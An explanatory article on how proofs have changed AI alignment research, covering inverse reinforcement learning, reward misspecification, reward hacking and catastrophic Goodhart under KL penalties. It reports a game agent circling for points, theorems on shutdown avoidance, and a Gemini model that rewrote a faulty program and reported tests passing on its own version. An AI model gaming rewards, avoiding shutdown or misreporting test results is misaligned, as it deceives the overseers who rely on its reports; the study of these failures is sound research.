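# Where mathematical proof has changed the conclusions of AI alignment research

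## What a theorem can and cannot say about an AI system

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it is experimental, but some researchers prove theorems. They describe an agent or a training process as a mathematical object, state their assumptions about it, and derive what follows. Their results address questions such as whether an observer can work out a person's goals from that person's behaviour, and whether a capable agent would let people switch it off.

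In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues published a proof that, in a range of simple environments, the optimal strategy for most goals keeps the agent's options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Turner later wrote that he had been wrong to study optimal strategies, that a critic had told him so at the time, and that ignoring the critic had made his work much less useful. He did not retract the proof, but he gave up the idea that optimal behaviour is a good guide to the AI systems people train.

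A theorem can be true and still leave the person who proved it with a mistaken view of AI. We therefore need to ask when a proof is a good reason to change one's mind about real systems, and in which cases people have done so.

### From a proof to a claim about AI

An argument from a theorem to a claim about AI has three steps. First, a proof derives a conclusion about a mathematical object from assumptions. Second, modelling assumptions connect that object to a real system by treating the two as alike in the ways that matter. Third, someone infers what the real system will do, or what people ought to build. The philosophers Bueno and French divide the use of mathematics in physics in much the same way, into immersion (carrying the physical situation over into mathematics), inference within the mathematics, and interpretation of the result.

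The usual mathematical object is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves between states by its actions and collects reward. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) defines it in the standard way, with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a starting distribution, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later rewards count for less.

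Suppose a delivery robot has three states: depot, shop and fallen. In the depot, it can take the stairs or the ramp. The stairs get it to the shop with probability 0.8 and leave it fallen with probability 0.2. The ramp gets it to the shop with probability 0.5. Otherwise boxes block the ramp, and the robot stays in the depot and chooses again at the next step. The shop and fallen states are final. The reward function gives 1 for each step in the shop and 0 otherwise.

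A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, discounted by a further factor of γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, a robot in the shop collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The average return from the depot is then:

- Stairs: 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2
- Ramp: V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V), which gives V = 4.5 / 0.55 ≈ 8.18

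A robot can take a ramp or the stairs, and mixing the two routes does no better than taking the ramp alone. It is a small theorem that the optimal policy always takes the ramp. The robot's owner might conclude that the robot will not fall down the stairs.

A mistake at any step can make that conclusion wrong. If someone forgot that a robot facing a blocked ramp can try again, they would value the ramp at 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, and the supposed theorem would be that the robot should take the stairs. Such mistakes do get published. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in which a major result was entirely wrong, according to the paper's own erratum.

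A theorem can also be correctly proved for the process on paper but not apply to the robot's actual building. The stairs become the better choice if boxes block the ramp more than about 71% of the time. At 80%, for example, the ramp is worth only about 6.4.

The proof and the model may also both be right, but the robot learned its route by trial and error. It found the ramp blocked on its first few mornings and has used the stairs ever since. The theorem describes the optimal policy, which the robot never learned. Turner's regret was about this gap between optimal and learned policies.

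Software can now do most of the work of checking proofs, with proof assistants such as Lean verifying every step of a proof written in their language. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer and people check the question, since deciding what to ask may be the part that nobody can delegate. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (Dougherty and von Hippel, 2026) gives examples where the wrong question is asked. A proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's meaning is nearly useless if it assumes that the program terminates. In another example, Dougherty and von Hippel asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program, ran the tests on its own version and reported that they passed.

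### Rewards that come from people

The robot's numbers are expected utilities, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. They depend on the value someone assigns to a fallen robot. If that value is 0, the stairs are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 before discounting. If the owner sets it to −20, the stairs are worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

Nobody can write down such numbers for every reply a language model might give, so developers learn them from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, developers fit a reward function that predicts the comparisons, and training pushes the model towards replies that score well. The fitted function is a proxy reward, which stands in for what people care about. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) equates the alignment problem with the mismatch between what people want and what the model learns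 from. The paper treats mathematics as an exceptional case where the mismatch can disappear, because if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, the measure of success matches the goal.

Elsewhere the proxy tends to be least reliable far from the replies that people compared, so developers usually hold the model near its starting point. They measure how far it has moved with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is the sum, over all actions, of π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). Suppose the robot at first chose its route by coin flip, and training has raised the ramp to 90%. Then

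KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The value is zero only when the two policies agree. It also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them gives about 0.511. RLHF typically maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a number the developer picks.

### Impossibility, convergence and bounds

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can meet a stated set of requirements. In practice, the list of requirements is the useful part. Anyone who still wants a method has to drop a requirement or add information that the proof left out.

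A convergence proof shows that a procedure reaches a stated outcome in the limit of time or data. Zhang's is worth a close look, because Lean has checked it. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for each pair of state and action. After each step the algorithm adjusts the entry for the pair it has just used:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

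Here α is the step size. Zhang proved that the table converges, with probability one, to the true optimal values. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a fixed policy for choosing actions. It also assumes that every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, that the possible times between visits to the same pair are not all multiples of some number greater than one, and that the step size at time t is 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

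The delivery robot breaks one of these conditions. Once it reaches the shop or falls, it never gets back to the depot, so the theorem does not apply until somebody carries it there. Zhang calls the condition on ν an artefact of the proof technique, and a proof on paper already covers ν = 1. Breaking an assumption therefore removes the guarantee but does not show that anything will go wrong. Even where the theorem applies, it gives no limit on how long the table will take to become accurate. It also covers only tables, whereas a language model is a neural network.

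Learning-theoretic bounds do give numerical limits, for finite data, on how far a learner's error or loss can exceed a benchmark. Hoeffding's inequality is a very simple related result. If the robot's owner watches the ramp on n independent mornings, the measured blockage rate differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 150 mornings and ε = 0.1, that is about 10%. A measured rate of 50% would then make it unlikely that the true rate is above 71%, where the stairs are the better choice, as long as the mornings are independent and next year's resemble them. Alignment research has few results of this kind for large models. According to *Alignment via Generalization*, the field still lacks a general theory that relates objective to proxy precisely and yields useful guarantees.

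Impossibility results are more common. Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) collects more than forty, some proved and some conjectured, and sorts them by mechanism. According to the paper, most arise because something small has to capture something larger.

| Mechanism | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Formal systems and programs cannot settle every question about themselves | Gödel's incompleteness theorems; Turing's undecidability result |
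| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | An observer cannot separate a person's preferences from their way of planning by behaviour alone |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many models of the world | "No free lunch": averaged evenly over all problems, every learning algorithm performs equally well |
| Tradeoffs | The requirements conflict | Arrow's theorem: no voting method satisfies a certain list of desirable conditions |
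| Intractability | A solution exists but costs too much time or memory | Some functions that a deep network represents compactly need a vastly larger shallow one |

The mechanism behind an impossibility result suggests how to get around it. "No free lunch" results lose their force when the problems have some structure, as real ones do. When the obstacle is indistinguishability, more data of the same sort will never help, but an extra assumption or another source of information might. Deductive results rule out certainty, and Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that 100% guarantees of safety are unattainable but probabilistic ones are still possible.

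Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or carry implicit assumptions that limit their use. They note that the proof of the law of requisite variety, an old result about how complex a controller has to be, requires perfect information and infinite speed. A proof that people cannot predict the actions of a superhuman AI depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence, and it does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough. They label the proofs of their own three new theorems as sketches.

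*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents limits meant to hold for any AI system, including a superintelligence, that contains information its operators want to keep users from extracting. As with the earlier results, readers should check how much such a broad result rules out, because a proof that no safeguard is perfect doesn't establish how good a safeguard can be.

### What counts as a changed conclusion

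The best evidence that a theorem changed a conclusion is a researcher's written statement that it did, preferably with the earlier view also on record. Turner's statement is very explicit, but he changed his mind because of an argument about whether his theorem was relevant.

A change in a method or research programme is somewhat weaker evidence, and it counts only if the people who made the change cite the theorem. A new training objective or an abandoned line of work might count. The theorem may have been one reason among several, and authors tend to make their reasons sound neater afterwards. A citation in support of a view the author already held is the weakest evidence, and even many such citations would show only that the theorem is well known.

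This standard will miss some real influence. A researcher who reads an impossibility proof and quietly drops an idea leaves no record.

### The dispute over theorems as a way of working

Cinera, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended proofs in *a brief case for theorems*. A good argument for the safety of a very powerful AI would have to remain valid as the system grew more capable, in situations unlike its training, and for any successor it built. It would also have to justify great confidence, since a failure might be catastrophic. Cinera argued that a theorem can meet all these requirements if its assumptions describe the real world, and that informal arguments may meet none of them.

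Cinera conceded that experiments may be the better guide if AI improves gradually and developers can fix each generation's problems before the next arrives. The case for theorems is strongest if progress comes in a sudden jump, the scenario that Cinera thought carried most of the catastrophic risk. One critic argued instead that people who think they have only one attempt should work on getting more attempts.

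Another critic imagined a team with a machine-checked proof that its training process produces a safe AI. The proof models training as a smooth curve, but real training moves in small jumps, and at one delicate point a jump sends the system in the wrong direction. Cinera answered that such a team had chosen its assumptions badly, and that researchers should start from weak assumptions, test the results against reality and build up from there. Cinera compared this to theorems about algorithms, which carry over to real computers with minor adjustments.

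Proofs have a mixed track record in practice. When a reader asked whether any field of security relies on them, people replying to *a brief case for theorems* pointed to cryptography and to the protocols blockchains use to reach agreement. One also mentioned planes and trains, citing anecdotal evidence. The same commenter noted that Cardano, a blockchain built around formal verification, had not overtaken the faster and less rigorous Ethereum, though Ethereum had the advantage of coming first. Another commenter wrote that proofs in deep learning have "by and large been a failure", because useful ones are rarely tractable for such complex systems.

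A large part of the difficulty is the amount of computation that proofs require. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* discusses Compact Proofs, an attempt to prove properties of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Even on a toy problem, the computation required grew at barely less than the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would multiply it by nearly eight. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write formally verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. He argues that developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those building generally capable AI.

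The objection that proof takes too much work applies to proofs about a particular trained network. Most theorems in alignment are about something more abstract, such as every agent that maximises a reward or every method of inferring goals from behaviour, and a mathematician can prove them without examining a network. The difficulty is then in justifying the modelling assumptions.

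## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from people's behaviour, so developers don't have to write one themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, while the inverse problem starts from a policy and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and building machines that do well at a particular task. The method appeals to alignment researchers because a machine that correctly inferred someone's goals could pursue them better than that person does, while one that only copied the person's behaviour would also copy their mistakes.

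### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell began with the easy case, a person who acts optimally. Call the action that the person takes in each state action 1. They proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, Pₐ is the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the return from each state if the person keeps acting the same way. So the states that the person's action leads to must be worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action would lead to.

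If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition always holds, so a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Other reward functions can also fit the same behaviour. The delivery robot takes the ramp whether a fall counts as 0 or as −20, so nobody could tell from its route how much its owner minds a fall. Ng and Russell chose among such reward functions with two rules of thumb, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. They preferred reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards, which leaves most states at zero.

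Watching the person in more situations also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents whose choices are good but partly random in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They proved that an observer can recover such an agent's reward function up to a constant after seeing it pursue the same goals under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. The ambiguity therefore looks manageable for people who are rational or nearly so.

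### When the person may be irrational

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption of near-rationality. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. The observer wants to find R. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the policy π = p(R) perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so further observation cannot help.

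"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies. Its first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function. If any planner is possible, a person's behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

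Suppose Nora sets her alarm for six so that she can go running, then switches it off and sleeps until eight. Most people would say that she wants to run but is weak-willed in the morning. Three degenerate readings fit equally well:

| Reading | What Nora wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | Exactly what she does: 1 point for setting the alarm at night, 1 for switching it off at six, 0 for anything else | She always takes the action with the most points |
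| Indifferent agent | Nothing: every action scores 0 | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| Perfect minimiser | The opposite of what she does: −1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | She always takes the action with the fewest points |

An assistant that accepted the first reading would let her sleep. Under the second, it would have no reason to do anything, and under the third, it would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do. All three readings correctly predict what she will do every future morning, so observing more mornings won't show which one is right.

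Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return it could have got. Whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Since a person's behaviour rules out no reward function, observing it does not lower that bound.

### Why simplicity does not help

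Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of their first theorem trivial. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. The paper's more surprising argument is that this preference fails when inferring a person's goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object.

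The simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits Nora's policy is enough to compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair. A few lines of code can then turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the perfect optimiser, the code gives an action 1 point if it matches the policy and 0 otherwise, then picks the action with the most points. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits.

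A fourth rival is harder to dismiss. It starts from the true pair, negates every reward, and has the planner flip the sign back before it plans. The behaviour is unchanged, and the program is barely longer. This version of Nora is as detailed as a real person, but all her goals are reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with examples. A true account of a person has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. The details of a reasonable account therefore seem to depend on who is judging as well as on the behaviour. If the conjecture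 is false, the true and degenerate pairs are still almost equally simple, and simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed pair whether or not the conjecture is true.

### Ways around the theorem

Complexity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and in a contrived language the true pair could be the shortest program. The proof requires a language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as picking the largest item in a list, as ordinary languages can. A language that made the true pair shorter than its rivals would need a good deal of human psychology built in, so its designer would already have to know that psychology.

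Another way out is to restrict the planners, either by banning those that ignore the reward or by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that someone could use the indifferent reading in half of all situations and the optimiser reading in the other half, which spreads the complexity as evenly as desired. The reversed pair also passes such tests, but the assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want excludes it.

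Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of premise a normative assumption. It is a belief about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that does not follow from observation alone. People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about them, so by the theorem they must share some of these assumptions. An AI trained on human writing might learn the assumptions from it, but someone would still have to decide that people's judgements of one another count as evidence.

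If Nora told the machine that she wants to run, it still could not infer her goal from that alone, because her words are also behaviour and the perfect minimiser would say the same thing. To use her words, the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption seems modest, and training on people's comparisons relies on a similar one. It is not perfectly safe, because even the order of the questions can change what people report about their values.

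The theorem also considers only people's behaviour, not the reasoning that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could observe Alice's reasoning would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but they would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

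A third source of information is what psychologists already know about biases. A bias sometimes makes a person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards near it, so an observer cannot tell from the choice which reward is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer can identify it, but only if they know that the person is an optimist.

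### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner from examples. The people were simulated, so their true goals were known. They moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulations used six kinds of planner: one optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident about where its moves would lead, one underconfident, and two that overvalued immediate rewards, only one of which anticipated that it would do so later. Each also had a noisy version that was more likely to choose better moves but did not always choose the best one (Boltzmann rationality).

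Shah and colleagues gave the network 8,000 demonstrations and tested two methods. In the first, they also gave it the goals behind 7,000 of the demonstrations. It learned the planner from those, then inferred the goals in the other 1,000. In the second, they gave it none of the goals. It first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrations. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the best possible true reward this earned.

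| Method | Average share of the best possible reward, over all 12 kinds of person |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with no such start | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm in place of the network, with no biases | 71.9% |

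The fifth row illustrates the theorem by showing that a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the goals behind it. Without the optimal start, the rewards the network inferred were nearly useless, yet it predicted behaviour better than the version with the start. When the walls moved and the goals stayed the same, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with the start.

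Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning an agent's biases does not make up for the accuracy lost by planning with a neural network instead of an exact algorithm. For the optimal agent, the exact algorithm earned 98.1%, and the two learned planners earned 87% to 89%. Their averages are more favourable to learning, because the exact algorithm earned under 9% for two of the noisy agents. The learned planners also don't require anyone to choose a bias in advance, but the experiments used small grids and no real people.

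### How accurate the model of the person has to be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that, for the standard models of human planning, a nearly correct assumption about how a person plans does not guarantee that the inferred goals are nearly correct. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies: 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means the rankings are more or less unrelated.

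One theorem concerns the discount factor γ. If the observer's value for it is wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 on the error is possible. A version of their example shows why. A commuter can go straight to work, which is worth 1, or stop at the gym on the way. Under reward function A, the stop is worth 0 and arriving at work afterwards is worth 2. Under B, the stop costs 90 and arriving afterwards is worth 102. If the commuter's γ is 0.9, the detour is worth the same either way:

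- A: 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- B: −90 + 0.9 × 102 = 1.8

Commuters with these two reward functions behave identically, so the observer has to give the same answer for both. Suppose the observer believes that γ is 0.89. The detour is then worth 1.78 under A and 0.78 under B, so going straight to work is better only under B. Any answer the observer gives will be wrong for one of the two commuters. Larger offsetting rewards produce the same problem with an even smaller error in γ.

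A similar theorem covers errors about how actions change the world. For example, two reward functions can be identical on a slippery floor and exact opposites on a dry one. A third result shows that if the observed policy contains small errors, even the opposite goals cannot be ruled out. In the simplest case, two people have very slight, opposite preferences about something, so they behave almost alike. Assuming that people care a certain amount overall does not remove the problem. However, the noisily rational model tolerates any error about how noisy the person is.

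These are worst-case results, so one odd pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Few commuters would assign a reward of −90 to the gym and 102 to arriving at work. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidates to plausible reward functions might restore some guarantees, provided the true one is still among them. In experiments, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

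Even a correct model of behaviour may not be enough if the machine has to act somewhere new. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that goals learned under any of the three standard models can lead to bad behaviour once the environment or the discount factor changes. Training in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that the learned reward will transfer if the environments differ enough in how actions work (their transition matrices must be linearly independent), even when the observer cannot identify the reward completely.

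*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) presents a method for finding a set of reward functions rather than a single one. Someone first specifies how far from optimal each of several imperfect demonstrators may be. The method then finds every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. It needs no ranking of the demonstrators or probabilistic model of their mistakes. The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since behaviour alone could not reveal them. Zero reward also satisfies any such limits, so some ambiguity remains, and the paper adds practical strategies for dealing with it.

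### Who changed course

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had reached much the same view by informal argument in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He thought that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, finding a reasonable account of what that person wants would still be a wide-open problem. To do better than people, a machine needs to know which of their actions are mistakes. Greater accuracy cannot provide this, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces the person. Armstrong and Mindermann added a proof, and showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to solve the problem.

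The strongest written evidence that researchers changed course is in the paper by Shah and colleagues. They describe learning biases purely from data as a natural idea that "hits a wall", citing Armstrong and Mindermann as well as Christiano. They then tried to add as few assumptions as possible, instead of none. The theorem also influenced their design. They started the network from an optimal planner because it could not otherwise distinguish a person who maximises a reward from one who minimises its opposite.

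This is evidence only of a change in method, since Shah and colleagues do not write that they ever expected the version without assumptions to work. The influence also ran in the other direction. Armstrong and Mindermann thank Christiano and Shah, and they cite an early anonymous version of the 2019 experiments as a promising first try. Skalse and Abate cite the theorem as related work but do not give it as a reason for their approach.

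## Optimising an imperfect reward

Any reward function that developers write down or infer from behaviour is likely to be somewhat wrong, so they train on a proxy for the true reward. In a 2016 example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, because that scored more points. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward goes up while the true reward goes down. Several theorems describe when this can happen and how far the true reward can fall. Others concern the usual safeguard of keeping the trained system close to its starting behaviour.

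### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two reward functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy can give two policies the same score when one is better under the true reward.

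In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and gets a reward for each room it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone has a higher proxy reward than the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together have a higher proxy reward than the kitchen alone |

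In the first row, leaving the kitchen out of the proxy does no harm. If one robot earns a higher proxy reward than another, it has cleaned at least one more of the other two rooms. The kitchen is worth only as much as one room, so the first robot's true reward is at least as high as the second's. In the second row, the proxy leaves out two rooms that are together worth more than the attic, so a robot that cleans only the attic earns a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than one that cleans only those two rooms.

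The robot in these examples either cleans a room or does not. Most trained systems choose partly at random, and the main theorem is much less encouraging for them. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither is trivial (giving every policy the same return), then they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. A useful proxy is therefore unhackable on such a set only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does.

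The proof relies on visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count, so it is linear in the counts. If two linear functions increase in the same direction, they rank all policies alike. Otherwise, a step in some direction raises one and lowers the other, and in an open set a small enough step in that direction always leads to another available policy.

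For example, suppose the cleaning robot from the first row now cleans each room with probability 0.5, which gives a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 1. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.45, the bedroom with probability 0.5 and the kitchen with probability 0.6, its true reward rises to 1.55 and its proxy reward falls to 0.95. Training that moved the robot from the second policy to the first would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

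This result does not extend to a finite set of policies, because there are gaps between them. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the smallest change it can make is a whole room, and swapping the attic for the kitchen does not change the true reward. More generally, if the true reward function is changed gradually until it reverses the order of two policies, some pair of policies must tie just before the first reversal. Because there are only finitely many pairs, the reward function at that moment has ties but no reversals, so it is unhackable without being equivalent to the original.

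Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic. They concluded that learned reward functions are better seen as aids to training than as specifications to optimise, but added that the "conservativeness of our chosen definitions" weakens this conclusion.

The definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. The cleaning robot lost only 0.05. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot is learning to wash dishes. One of its possible policies solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, which makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but training would almost certainly never find that policy. They call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

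### How much an error can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved under stronger assumptions that the loss can be unlimited. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and the robot's proxy includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so increasing one indefinitely means reducing another. Each feature also has diminishing returns, so further increases are worth less relative to the resources they use. At least one omitted feature can fall very far. If the robot keeps optimising the same proxy, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the proxy includes.

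One example is a recommendation system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. People benefit at first, because the system improves things they care about. Later it reduces diversity and well-being so much that people are worse off overall than when it started.

The assumptions suggest two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted features constant, gains in a suitable proxy are real gains. A person can also keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment, which works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. In the model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome. It is hard to see how a real system could hold constant many features that nobody has told it about, a difficulty Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge.

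Even a slight error in a proxy reward can be harmful if the agent has a long time to exploit it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal with a large reward, M. After reaching the final goal, it must spend a very long time in another state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the agent does best by staying there forever, which earns it M/20 on average.

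### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers using RLHF hope that the KL penalty keeps the model where the reward is accurate enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the penalty can fail to do this when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, so enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.

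A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose that some reply is no better than average but has an error of M in its reward, and that the starting model gives it with probability q = 1/M³. A new policy gives this reply with probability α = 1/√M and otherwise copies the starting model. If the starting model's average reward is zero, the new policy's average proxy reward is about αM = √M. When α is small but much larger than q, the KL divergence is approximately

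α × ln(α/q) = (1/√M) × ln(M³/√M) = 2.5 × ln M / √M

| Error M | Probability under the starting model | Probability under the new policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0046 |

As M increases, the gain grows without limit and the KL divergence goes to zero, because √M grows faster than ln M. The same is true if q is 1/Mᵏ for any k above 1, with the factor 2.5 replaced by k − 0.5. But if q had an exponential tail, such as e⁻ᴹ, ln(1/q) would be M, and the KL divergence would be almost as large as the gain.

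The proof by Kwa and colleagues covers every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. It raises the probability of all rewards above a threshold t to about c/t, where c is a constant, and then lets t increase. They also proved that if the true value of the replies is light-tailed, its average approaches the starting model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. The optimised model then has an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that people who read a sample of the model's replies might not notice anything wrong, because it almost always behaves like the starting model.

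The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. They also show that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the average true value as large as one likes.

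To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 replies from a chat model. The rewards mostly followed a rough bell curve, which is light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. Because random samples seldom reach the extremes, they also searched for text that Starling would give an unusually high reward. A model that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, far less for that divergence than in the table above.

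These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in 2023 that optimising a learned reward too far makes the true reward fall. If light tails and independence rule this out, one of the conditions must usually fail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails, because whatever makes a reply's learned reward too high may also make the reply bad. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, choosing the replies with the highest learned reward still selects mediocre ones when only mediocre replies have large errors.

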